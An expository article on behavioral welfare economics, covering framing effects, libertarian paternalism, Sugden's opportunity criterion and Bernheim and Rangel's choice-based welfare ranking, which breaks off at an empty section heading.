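# Behavioral Welfare Economics, Inconsistent Choices and the Opportunity Criterion

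## Why inconsistent choices are a problem for measuring welfare

Welfare economics is the study of whether policies, markets and other arrangements leave people better or worse off. This requires a measure of each person's welfare, which economists usually infer from her own choices. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, they conclude that she prefers tea and is better off with it. From the 1970s, psychologists and behavioral economists collected evidence that choices often change with details that seem to have no bearing on welfare, such as the wording of a question or the position of a dish on a counter. If a person takes tea under one wording and coffee under another, her choices don't show which drink leaves her better off. Behavioral welfare economics is the study of what economists can still conclude about the welfare of people who choose inconsistently, and on what grounds.

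### From choices to welfare

Revealed preference means inferring what a person prefers from what she chooses. Da Silva and Bonini present the textbook case in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought.

A single purchase reveals very little about how a person ranks her options. Economists want a ranking of all the options that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, she ranks x at least as high as y, y at least as high as x, or both, in which case she is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. If the number of options is finite, an economist can then give each one a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for higher-ranked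 options. The person behaves as if she chose an option with the highest utility from every menu, where utility indicates only rank.

Some choices do not fit any such ordering. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a person chooses x from a menu that also contains y, she can choose y from another menu containing x only if she would choose x from it just as willingly. Schenone (2023) explains that if she passes this test, her revealed preference is complete and transitive, and it rationalizes her choices, meaning that she chooses a highest-ranked option from every menu. If she fails, either her revealed preference is not complete and transitive or it does not rationalize her choices, and the failure alone does not show which.

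Although the axiom only compares pairs of choices, anyone who satisfies it on every menu of two and three dishes must have transitive preferences. Suppose a diner takes cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt, and yoghurt over cake, each time from a menu of two. She has never reversed herself on any pair, but her preferences are circular. If she is then offered all three dishes at once, any choice violates the axiom. Taking the cake conflicts with her earlier choice of yoghurt over cake, taking the fruit conflicts with her choice of cake over fruit, and taking the yoghurt conflicts with her choice of fruit over yoghurt. Real shopping records rarely cover every menu, and Da Silva and Bonini note that choices may then avoid all direct reversals and still fit no complete and transitive ordering. For such data, economists use stronger conditions that also exclude longer circles.

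To measure welfare, economists take the further step of treating the ordering as a ranking of how good each option is for the person, and count her as better off when she gets something higher on it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of an office worker who never takes skim milk when full-fat milk is available. An economist can attribute to her a stable preference for full fat and, if everybody in her office shares it, will recommend full fat for the office fridge. The usual defense of treating the ordering this way is that it avoids paternalism. The ordering supposedly captures what the person thinks is in her own interest, so a policy that follows it defers to her view rather than imposing someone else's. Thoma finds this plausible as long as the choices are consistent and the person has no false beliefs about important features of the options.

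### Same options, different choices

The best-known evidence against consistency is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease forecast to kill 600 people, and that two programs were available to fight it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and a separate group in terms of deaths.

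| Wording | Respondents | Chose the certain program | Chose the risky program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% (200 saved) | 28% (one-third chance of saving all 600, otherwise none) |
| Lives lost | 155 | 22% (400 deaths) | 78% (one-third chance of no deaths, otherwise 600) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the certain program is the same in both rows, and so is the risky one. Yet most students chose the certain program under one wording and the risky one under the other. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by proposing that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. Whatever the mechanism,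 the result conflicts with what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call the invariance criterion of rational choice, which requires that different descriptions of the same problem not produce different preferences.

Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not observe anyone reversing a choice. But 72 percent chose the certain program under one wording and 78 percent chose the gamble under the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have switched programs had they seen the other wording. The wordings also may not be quite equivalent. The phrase "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a student who read 200 as a minimum had a reason to favor that program.

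Another problem in the same paper removes that doubt. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions side by side, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 percent chose the opposite pair. The popular pair adds up to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair adds up to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, and all of them chose the better one. A modified version with real money produced much the same pattern as the original.

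In the money problem, it is easy to call one of the answers a mistake because people prefer more money to less. The disease problem has no counterpart to that extra $10. A reasonable person could choose either to save 200 people for certain or to gamble on saving everyone. She clearly should not do both, but we cannot tell from the inconsistency which choice she ought to drop.

The disease problem is also about the lives of strangers, whereas a measure of welfare concerns what is good for the person choosing. The standard example of inconsistent choices that affect the chooser is set in a cafeteria. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order in which she arranges the food influences what her customers take. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reduces the case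 to one customer, Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. Both papers present the cafeteria as a hypothetical case.

Joe's choices conflict even though his menu is the same on both days. Infante and colleagues suppose that he would pay a small premium for whichever dish is more prominent. Someone indifferent between cake and fruit would pay nothing extra for either, so an economist cannot treat Joe as indifferent and conclude that both dishes would do equally well. He has a definite preference each time he chooses, and it changes with the display.

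Field and laboratory evidence suggests that Joe's case is plausible. Infante and colleagues recount a study, reported in 1998 by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Being hungry when choosing is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar a week later.

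In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler measured the same sort of effect in money. They randomly assigned students to two groups. Choosers picked between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while sellers first received the mug and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. Cost–benefit analysts, who measure welfare by adding up money values, would get a total more than twice as large if they used the sellers' values instead of the choosers'. Infante and colleagues grant that the gap looks irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

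Context is any feature of a choice situation that affects the choice but that the economist judges irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the display, the time of day or the form of the question. In formal work, economists call such a feature an ancillary condition or a frame. Whether a choice counts as inconsistent therefore depends partly on the economist's judgment. Joe may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, in which case he has never contradicted himself. Infante and colleagues take this point from the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that whether someone has violated a principle of rationality depends on how the theorist divides up the world. Most people would agree that a dish's place on the counter does not affect how good it is for Joe. Other features, such as his mood, are harder to classify.

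### The two assumptions

Standard welfare economics assumes that a person's choices are consistent, so that one stable ordering explains what she chooses in every context. It also assumes that satisfying her preferences is what counts in judging how well off she is. Experiments can test the first assumption, and the evidence above counts heavily against it. The second is a value judgment, so experiments alone cannot refute it, but if choices are inconsistent, it is no longer clear which preferences it refers to.

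While Joe's choices stay the same across contexts, an economist can hold both that he is always the best judge of his own good and that what is good for him does not depend on the display. Once his choices vary, the economist can't hold both principles. If every choice of Joe's is right, then cake is better for him on one day and fruit on the other, and he has no stable welfare ranking. If the display cannot change how cake and fruit rank for him, at least one of his choices went against his own good, and somebody has to determine which.

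Some inconsistent choices are easy to identify as mistakes. Energy suppliers may sell the same product under different tariffs, and Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who fails to find the cheapest one has made a mistake by her own standards. Economists could correct for inconsistency and otherwise measure welfare as before if most of it were of this sort, but Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, thinks it is not. He regards the failures of the conventional theory as systemic, and expects that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences at all.

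Scholars have responded in three main ways. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2007, 2009) keep choice as the guide to welfare but give up a complete ordering, since they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Others look for true preferences. They keep preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare and try to restore consistency by asking what people would choose without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. This group includes the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein, who support steering people's choices without coercion, a policy they call libertarian paternalism. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden gives up both preference satisfaction as the measure and the assumption of consistency. He judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they offer each person, however incoherent that person's preferences are.

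In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin revived the idea of measuring welfare by experienced utility, the pleasure and pain that a person actually feels, rather than by choice. Inconsistent choices are not a direct problem for this measure, but someone has to decide how to add up feelings from different moments. Infante and colleagues also observe that people's reports of their own happiness shift with whatever currently holds their attention.

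The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which starts from what people are able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a functioning as a state or activity that a person has achieved, and a capability as her real opportunity to achieve it. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) uses travelling as an example of a functioning, and the real opportunity to travel as the corresponding capability. A woman who stays at home because she likes it there has the capability without the functioning. Her neighbor, who stays at home because he cannot get his wheelchair onto any train or bus, has neither.

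## Two early proposals, 2003–2004: correct people's errors or protect their opportunities

### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein use the cafeteria director to argue that economists cannot simply reject paternalism, since she has to put the food in some order. They call a policy paternalistic if its designer chose it to influence people in a way that makes them better off. The director could arrange the food to make her customers best off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible. The first option is paternalistic, but they doubt that anyone would recommend the other two. The first option is also libertarian, because a customer who wants cake can still take it.

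Employers face a similar problem with retirement savings. A 401(k) is a savings plan that American firms offer their staff. Under the usual rule, an employee joins only if she fills in a form, while under automatic enrollment she joins unless she opts out. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrollment raised initial participation from 49 to 86 percent. An employer can't stay neutral by making every employee choose, because that rule also affects enrollment. It produces more enrollment than the usual rule and less than automatic enrollment, and many employees would rather not have to choose.

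These examples show that influence is often unavoidable, but not that paternalism is, because paternalism as defined above depends on the designer's purpose. A director who arranged the dishes to shorten the queue would change what people ate without trying to improve their diets. The case for libertarian paternalism therefore also needs the judgment that someone who is going to influence people anyway should do it for their good, which requires knowing what is good for them.

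Thaler and Sunstein want to measure a person's welfare "as objectively as possible", and they do not always accept her choices as evidence of it. They call a choice inferior if she would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. The standard is still her own judgment, but as it would be without her actual limitations. The test works only if she would then make a definite choice. This is easy to accept for an employee who meant to join the plan and lost the form, but harder for Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. He already knows what both dishes are, and unless he is trying to resist the cake, more willpower would change nothing. A central dispute later arose over whether an error-free choice exists in cases like his.

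In a longer article from the same year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) accept that people's preferences are often ill-formed and that defaults and framing inevitably influence their choices. This makes it difficult for a planner to learn what people want by watching what they choose. They would like her to do a cost–benefit analysis of each possible rule. Where she can't, they suggest that she follow what most people would choose if they had to decide explicitly, require everyone to decide, or pick the rule that leads the fewest people to opt out. They admit that following the majority is circular if the majority's choice depends on the default.

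Counting opt-outs seems to have the same weakness, since the two authors attribute the power of defaults partly to inertia. Comparing the two enrollment rules gives better evidence. Where employers match contributions, most employees eventually join under the usual rule, but very few leave under automatic enrollment. If inertia were the whole explanation, employees would stay where they started under both rules. The difference is some reason to think that most employees want to save. Joe's case has no such asymmetry, because he follows the display whichever way it is arranged.

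Their proposals also go beyond choices that a planner cannot avoid. A cafeteria could move its desserts to a separate location, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. Some diners would welcome the help in resisting dessert, but those who want it would have to walk farther. In a savings program called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to increase their contributions whenever they get a raise, and they can leave at any time. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years.

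### Opportunity and responsibility

Sugden writes for the people who will live under a plan, rather than for planners as Thaler and Sunstein do. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he describes his approach as contractarian, meaning that he looks for proposals that each individual can value from her own point of view, not for an overall judgment of what is good for society. He therefore needs a standard that each person could accept as representing her interests, and incoherent preferences cannot provide one.

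In the 2004 paper, Sugden starts from the intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value and turns it into a test of economic systems. He had named the test after responsibility in the preceding working paper, *The responsibility criterion* (Sugden 2003).

An example in the 2005 paper helps explain why someone might value the opportunity to act on an unstable preference. On a hot day, Sugden goes into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He wants something cold but normally dislikes sweetness, and after some hesitation he buys a can. Suppose he would have left without one if the cans had been on a lower shelf. An economist could not then use his purchase to rank the drink above no drink. Yet after thinking about it, he still values having been able to buy the drink, and he values opportunities to act on such unstable preferences.

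Economists who favor markets have traditionally appealed to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices, and nobody else's judgment, determine what counts as good for them. They have usually also assumed that those choices reveal coherent preferences. Sugden thinks the principle can be separated from the assumption. A monarch says what she wants and her subjects obey, without an observer first deciding how much weight her preferences deserve. Similarly, producers in a competitive market have an incentive to supply whatever people want and will pay for, and they need not ask whether buyers have a good reason for wanting it.

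Someone whose preferences change also needs a reason to care about opportunities that she may later use in ways she would not approve of now. Sugden's reason is that she is a continuing locus of responsibility. She regards her future choices as her own, even if she doesn't know what they will be or would not currently like them. Sugden calls a person with this attitude a responsible agent. Whatever she can do tomorrow is an opportunity for her, whichever preferences she turns out to have. Leaving the decision to her future self does not commit her to acting on impulse, because she may deliberate tomorrow or cultivate better tastes in the meantime.

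### What the criterion requires

To make this precise, Sugden uses an exchange economy, a model in which people start with fixed stocks of goods and can only trade them. He and Ben McQuillin revised the criterion slightly in a 2012 paper. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden 2016) restates the revised version, given below.

In the model, everyone starts with some quantity of each good, one of which is money, and more money is always desirable. A person's opportunity set contains all the trades open to her, where a trade specifies how much of each good she gains or gives up. A regime is a list of opportunity sets, one for each person. A combination of trades, one for each person, is feasible if the gains and losses of every good add up to zero, since a person can gain a good only if someone else gives it up. One trade dominates another if it leaves the person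 with more money and the same amount of everything else.

A regime satisfies the opportunity criterion if it meets two conditions:

1. The trades that people actually choose from their opportunity sets are feasible in combination.
2. For every feasible combination of trades that the regime does not allow, at least one person's opportunity set contains a trade that dominates her part of the combination.

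The first condition rules out regimes that offer people more than the economy can deliver. The second allows a regime to leave out a possible combination of trades only if somebody can already get the same goods and keep more money, and so has no reason to take part. If no one has such an option, everybody might want to make the trades together, but the regime prevents them from doing so.

Suppose Ann has four apples and £10, while Ben has £10 and no apples. If the regime forbids all trade, each can only keep what they have. Ann could sell Ben an apple for £1, and neither has an option that dominates this trade, so the regime fails the opportunity criterion. Now suppose both can trade any number of apples at £1 each, and Ann chooses to sell two and Ben to buy two. This regime does not fail for preventing Ann from selling an apple for £3, because Ben can buy one for £1. If the government then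 limited each person to trading one apple, the regime would fail again, because Ann and Ben could no longer exchange two apples for £2. It would fail even if neither wanted to trade the second apple.

Neither condition refers to preferences. The model assumes only that each person makes a predictable choice from each opportunity set in a given economy. Her choice between two bundles can depend on what else is available or on what she owned at the start, so the model can include people who value a mug more highly once they own it.

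For the same reason, the criterion gives the cafeteria director no basis for choosing how to arrange her display, although Thaler and Sunstein argued that she has to choose some order. Joe can take cake or fruit under either arrangement, so his opportunities are the same.

### How competition satisfies it

In the 2004 model, rational arbitrageurs trade with consumers who may be nonrational. Arbitrageurs profit by buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In Sugden's later description of the model, these traders come from outside the economy and compete to offer trades to its members.

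Suppose one trader buys apples from Ann at 50p and sells them to Ben at £1.50. A rival can offer Ann 60p, charge Ben £1.40, take both customers and still make 80p on each apple. Another trader can undercut the rival in turn, and this continues as long as there is a margin worth competing for. The process ends in a Nash equilibrium, in which no trader could earn more by changing only her own offers. Everyone can then trade freely at market-clearing prices, at which the amounts that people choose to buy match the amounts that others choose to sell. Traders have to predict total demand well enough to set these prices, but they do not have to predict every individual's behavior.

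Sugden's central result is that this economy satisfies the opportunity criterion in equilibrium. The idea of the proof is to value every trade at market prices. If person i gains m of money and q₁, q₂ and so on of the other goods, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, the value of her trade is

v = m + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

where anything she gives up counts as negative. Since she has to pay the market price for what she gets, her opportunity set contains every trade within her means for which v is zero or less.

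Any feasible combination of trades that the regime does not allow must include at least one person whose trade is worth more than zero at market prices. In a feasible combination, the gains and losses of each good cancel out across people, so the values of all the trades add up to zero. Somebody else must therefore have a trade worth less than zero, say –£2. She could have obtained the same goods at market prices and kept £2 more, so her opportunity set contains a trade that dominates her part of the combination. This establishes the second condition. The first holds because prices clear the market.

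This argument does not depend on what anyone prefers. The corresponding result in standard welfare economics is that competitive markets lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no one can become better off without making someone else worse off. Sugden points out that if people did have coherent preferences and always preferred more money, an economy that satisfied the criterion would also be Pareto optimal.

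Sugden also notes that neither standard takes distribution into account. If Ben starts with no apples and no money, he can buy nothing at any positive price, yet the market still satisfies the criterion. Sugden therefore claims only that markets are good at providing private goods to people who own something that others value.

### Trading in a circle

People with incoherent preferences seem especially vulnerable in a market, because a trader might lead them through a series of exchanges that leaves them poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes how philosophers use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

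The diner described earlier prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt, and yoghurt to cake. She has a cake, and she will pay up to 50p to exchange any dessert for one she prefers. A trader offers her yoghurt for the cake and 50p, then fruit for the yoghurt and 50p, and finally the original cake for the fruit and 50p. She accepts each time. She now has the cake she started with and £1.50 less, and if her preferences have not changed, the trader can begin again.

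This works only if she has nobody else to trade with. A second trader could offer the same exchanges for 40p each and still make £1.20 a round, and a third could charge 30p. If each exchange costs a trader 2p in time and handling, competition will drive the fee down to about 2p, and a full round will cost the diner 6p.

Without handling costs, she would lose nothing. Suppose every trader buys and sells cake at £3, yoghurt at £2.90 and fruit at £2.70. She gets 10p back when she exchanges cake for yoghurt and another 20p when she exchanges yoghurt for fruit, then pays 30p to return to cake. As long as prices stay the same, the price differences around any circle of exchanges add up to zero. Sugden can therefore describe the overall effects of money pumps in a competitive environment as benign. Traders may hope to exploit inconsistent consumers, but competition between them produces the uniform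 prices at which everyone else can trade.

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv reached a related conclusion for people whose preferences change over time. In *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007), they allow consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behavior, right or wrong, and find that competition protects people whom a monopolist could have exploited. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that without trading costs, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is generically impossible, meaning that it could occur only in exceptional cases. With trading costs, such losses become plausible, but only for people who are wrong about how they will behave later. The diner's 6p is such a loss if she doesn't foresee that she will end up back at the cake.

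Competition therefore limits what people lose through inconsistency, but they may still lose something. If the diner can deal with only one trader, or prices move between her trades, she may lose much more. Sugden's defense of markets has to account for these losses too.

### Losses that people choose

Sugden discusses such a loss in the 2005 paper. He imagines a man who can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. If he buys it, he can sell it back for £9 before the draw. His mood changes unpredictably between happy and unhappy, and each is equally likely. When he is unhappy, he likes risk and would rather have the ticket than £11. When he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket. If he is unhappy when he can buy the ticket and happy when he can sell it, he ends up £2 poorer and without a ticket.

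He might be better off if somebody removed one of his options. To analyze this as a conventional economist would, Sugden treats the two moods as two selves and gives each outcome a utility. Buying and keeping the ticket is worth 2 to the unhappy self and –2 to the happy self. For both selves, not buying is worth 0 and buying and then selling is worth –1. The man is unhappy at the start, when he decides whether to buy.

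| Arrangement | Expected utility, unhappy self | Expected utility, happy self |
|---|---|---|
| He can buy, and can sell later | 0.5 | –1.5 |
| He can buy but cannot sell | 2 | –2 |
| He cannot buy | 0 | 0 |

The unhappy self would rather stop the happy one from selling than leave the man free, and the happy self would rather stop the unhappy one from buying. Whatever weight the economist gives each self, averaging their utilities ranks at least one of these restrictions above leaving the man free.

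Sugden concludes that the mistake is dividing the man in two. The continuing person is whoever acts at each moment, so he wanted to buy and did, and later wanted to sell and did. On this view, the opportunity to act on his preferences as he feels them is what matters to him.

He supports this with a rule for comparing sets of options. One set is at least as valuable as another if, for each option in the second, the first contains an option that is at least as good under every preference the person might have. In either mood, the man would rather not buy the ticket than buy it and resell it at a £2 loss, so if he could pick his final outcome in a single decision, he would lose nothing by having that option removed. But he decides in stages. Once he has bought the ticket, he can no longer avoid paying for it, and he has to choose between keeping it and getting £9 back. He might want either,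 so a ban on resale takes away something of value. A ban on buying does too, since he might want the ticket at the start. By this rule the unrestricted arrangement is the most valuable, even though it is the only one in which he can end up with the £2 loss.

The obvious objection is that he may later wish someone had stopped him from buying or from selling, and it seems odd to tell him then that the arrangement served him well. Sugden replies that the man can admit that he bought at a high price and sold at a low one, and still regard both decisions as his own, without blaming either on weakness of will. Sugden later described a responsible agent as someone who does not complain to others about the results of his private choices, because he is responsible for them. Such an agent also does not owe anyone an explanation for those choices.

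Sugden does not deny that the man is £2 worse off, but he denies that the loss is a fault in the arrangement. In his view, the arrangement would have failed the man if it had prevented him from doing what he wanted at the time. This may convince people who already think of their future choices as their own, but it gives those who fear what they will do next week little reason to change their minds. Sugden concedes that his view of opportunity may not be to everyone's taste, but claims to have shown that people can hold it coherently.

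In a 2015 review of this work, Christian Schubert objects that the responsible person is not a convincing role model, because he responds to uncertainty about his future preferences by rejecting every kind of self-constraint. The comparison rule does have that consequence, because if removing options can never make the responsible person better off, a chance to remove his own options is worth nothing to him. But people sometimes do want to bind themselves. Sugden gives the example of a moderate drinker who supports laws that limit the serious decisions people can make while drunk.

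In his answer to Schubert, Sugden accepts that he was perhaps wrong to present the responsible agent so uncritically, and that the criterion may need amending for people who want protection from harmful and addictive products. He maintains that such cases are exceptional, and that people far more often choose inconsistently without wanting anyone to restrain them. But the exceptions matter for his defense of markets, because a competitive market will sell a person a way to bind herself and then sell her a way to escape. If she can bind herself only when the law forbids others to trade with her, the opportunity criterion counts against the law she wants.

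## Welfare from choices that do not conflict: Bernheim and Rangel, 2007–2016

Sugden responded to inconsistent choices by giving up preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, keep more of the standard approach. They start from the view that it is better to give a person what she would choose than what someone else would choose for her. People who choose inconsistently in some respects are consistent in many others, so an economist can rank a person's options where her choices agree and leave them unranked where her choices conflict.

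Bernheim and Rangel set out the full theory in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), which they published as an article in 2009. They point out two ways to understand standard welfare economics. Choices may matter because they reveal what a person really wants, or they may matter in their own right, in which case preferences and utility are only tools for summarizing and predicting them. They take the second view, so they do not need to work out what someone really wants when her choices conflict.

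Using choices to judge welfare requires a reason to respect them, and Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers two. One is that choices are a good guide to well-being. If a man consistently chooses A over B, and nobody can get him to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing him, it seems safe to conclude that he is better off with A. The other is the libertarian view that people have a right to determine their own lives, whatever this does for their well-being. When someone chooses in confusion, the first reason gives an economist grounds for ignoring the choice, but it is less clear that the second does.

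### The unambiguous choice relation

A generalized choice situation is a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an ancillary condition. In the cafeteria, X contains cake and fruit on both days, and d is the display. C(X, d) is what the person is willing to choose in that situation. For Joe, this is whichever of the two is displayed more prominently.

The economist then selects a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations from which she agrees to take guidance about welfare. She might leave out a choice that Joe made after someone lied to him about the dishes. Within this domain, the unambiguous choice relation P* has the following definition:

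x P* y if the person is never willing to choose y in any welfare-relevant situation (X, d) where X contains both x and y.

The person may choose a third option instead of x in some of these situations, as long as she never chooses y.

Bernheim illustrated the relation in 2016 with a woman called Norma. She never takes a pear, a banana or an orange when she can have an apple, and never takes an orange when she can have any of the others. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the context. Replacing Norma's orange with any of the other fruits therefore makes her better off, but replacing her pear with a banana has an ambiguous effect.

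The same approach gives money values as ranges. If the lowest price a man would accept for two football tickets varies with the context from $50 to $60, using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. Suppose one student in the mug experiment would have valued the mug at both medians, $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. An economist can conclude, without deciding which valuation is right, that getting the mug for $2 would make her better off and getting it for $9 would make her worse off. At $5 the effect would be ambiguous.

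If choices satisfy the usual axioms and do not vary with the ancillary condition, P* is the same as the standard revealed preference ranking. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* approaches that ranking as inconsistencies shrink, which supports the common belief that the standard method is roughly right for people who are nearly consistent.

### Options and conditions of choice

An economist could remove Joe's inconsistency by treating "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" as different options. But if she included every feature of a situation in an option's description, each option would be available only once, and she could learn nothing from one choice about any other.

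To separate characteristics of an option from conditions of choice, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses for the person. A feature that stays the same can count as a characteristic of the option. If a feature necessarily changes because it refers to the person choosing, it is a condition of choice, and the economist should treat it as ancillary if it affects behavior. For example, a red car is still red when somebody else picks it, so a planner who must give a man a red or a green car can sensibly ask which he would choose.

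The time of choosing is different, because a planner could learn nothing from a man's choices if it were made part of his options. Suppose he will receive either x or y on Friday. He chooses x if he decides on Friday, but y if he decides on Thursday. We could remove the conflict by calling his options "x chosen by him on Friday" and "y chosen by him on Thursday", but a planner can't give him either one. She can only give him "x chosen by the planner" or "y chosen by the planner", and he has never chosen between those. To learn anything from his choices, she has to treat x and y as the options and accept that he has chosen inconsistently between them.

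The test also helps with the workers who chose snacks a week ahead. A worker's hunger when he eats his snack does not depend on who ordered it, so it can matter to how good the snack is for him. The hour when he places the order, however, is a condition of choice.

This is a practical reason for setting conditions of choice aside, and it does not show that people don't care about them. In Bernheim's example, a man divides some money with a partner. He splits it equally to avoid feeling guilty, but he might be happiest if somebody else gave him all of it. His choices cannot reveal this, because whenever he chooses he is responsible for the result. A planner who copied him would split the money equally and perhaps leave him less happy than she could have. Bernheim uses the example against economists who try to infer well-being from choices, but in it the man's well-being also depends on who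 chooses. By 2016, Bernheim had made the assumption explicit, writing that the least problematic way to get a usable theory is to assume that people care about the conditions of choosing only insofar as these affect what they choose.

Economists who disagree can draw the line elsewhere and still use P*. If they then reach different conclusions about someone's welfare, they can at least trace the disagreement to where each of them drew the line.

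### Why P* has no cycles

If a welfare ranking contains a cycle, each option in the cycle is worse than another, so the ranking can't be used to choose among them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles if every finite menu appears in the welfare-relevant domain under at least one ancillary condition and the person is willing to choose something in every situation in the domain.

To prove this for three options, suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and consider the menu that contains all three. The person cannot choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption.

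Their Example 1 applies this to someone who chooses like the diner with circular preferences, and also specifies what she chooses when offered all three options at once. Let a be the cake, b the fruit and c the yoghurt. There are no ancillary conditions.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

She never chooses b from either of the two menus that contain both a and b, so a P* b. She also never chooses c from a menu that contains b, so b P* c. But a and c are unranked, because she chooses c from the third menu and a from the fourth. P* is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycle, and a planner can still use it. On the full menu, a is the only option the planner cannot improve on, because b is worse than a and c is worse than b. If the menu contains only a and c, neither is an improvement on the other.

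If the last menu is removed from the domain, the only evidence about a and c is that the diner chose c, so c P* a, and P* cycles from a to b to c and back to a. A planner who had to pick one of the three desserts for her would find each worse than another. The proof no longer applies because the domain does not contain every finite menu.

This limits the result's use with real shopping records, which rarely cover every menu. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the economist knows what the person would choose from the missing menus, either by observing her or by using a reliable model of her behavior. If the model is wrong, P* will still have no cycles, but it may rank the options wrongly.

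### Never overruling a choice

The second main result explains why Bernheim and Rangel use P* rather than another relation. They want a ranking that never overrules choice. If a person is willing to choose y from a menu in some welfare-relevant situation, the ranking must not place anything else on that menu above y. A ranking that left every pair unranked would pass this test but be useless. P* is the most discerning ranking that passes, meaning that it ranks every pair that any of the others ranks.

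To see why, suppose that another ranking places x above y and P* does not. By the definition of P*, the person was willing to choose y in some welfare-relevant situation where x was also available. The other ranking implies that she could have done better by choosing x, so it overrules her choice.

An option can also be as good as any other on a menu even though the person never chooses it from that menu. In an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Leaving with nothing might be best for him when there are thirty flavors, since that is what he does. Or strawberry might still be best, since he picks it when the decision is simpler, and the large display may have overwhelmed him. His choices support both views,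 so P* does not rank the jam against leaving with nothing.

In 2016, Bernheim strengthened the case for P* by listing three properties that a welfare ranking should have. It should contain no cycles, rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and never overrule a welfare-relevant choice. P* is the only ranking with all three. This result depends heavily on the third property, which some economists may reject. If a man takes fruit over cake on 99 days out of 100, they may want to ignore the exception. Bernheim and Rangel reply that counting situations is arbitrary, because an economist can always invent more variations of the same one. The rare situation might also be the one in which he thinks most clearly.

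Because P* does not overrule any of Joe's choices, it cannot rank the fruit and the cake or give the cafeteria director a reason to prefer either arrangement. Sugden's opportunity criterion does not give her a reason either. Thaler and Sunstein can recommend displaying the fruit more prominently only if they have grounds for excluding the choices Joe makes when the cake is more prominent.

Bernheim and Rangel come closer to Sugden in the theory of markets. They show that if every choice is welfare-relevant, no feasible alternative to a competitive equilibrium is better for everyone according to P*. In an economy where people only trade, the argument resembles Sugden's. If Ann would unambiguously choose another bundle over the one she bought, she must have been unable to afford that other bundle. If this were true of everyone, the alternative bundles together would cost more than all the goods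 people started with, which is impossible because they would have to consist of those same goods.

The theorem allows almost any inconsistency in consumers' choices, but the more those choices conflict, the less it establishes. If P* ranked nothing, no alternative would be better for everyone, and every possible allocation would count as efficient. Sugden's criterion does not weaken in this way, because it compares trades by the money and goods they leave a person with, regardless of what she would choose.

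### One person, several rankings

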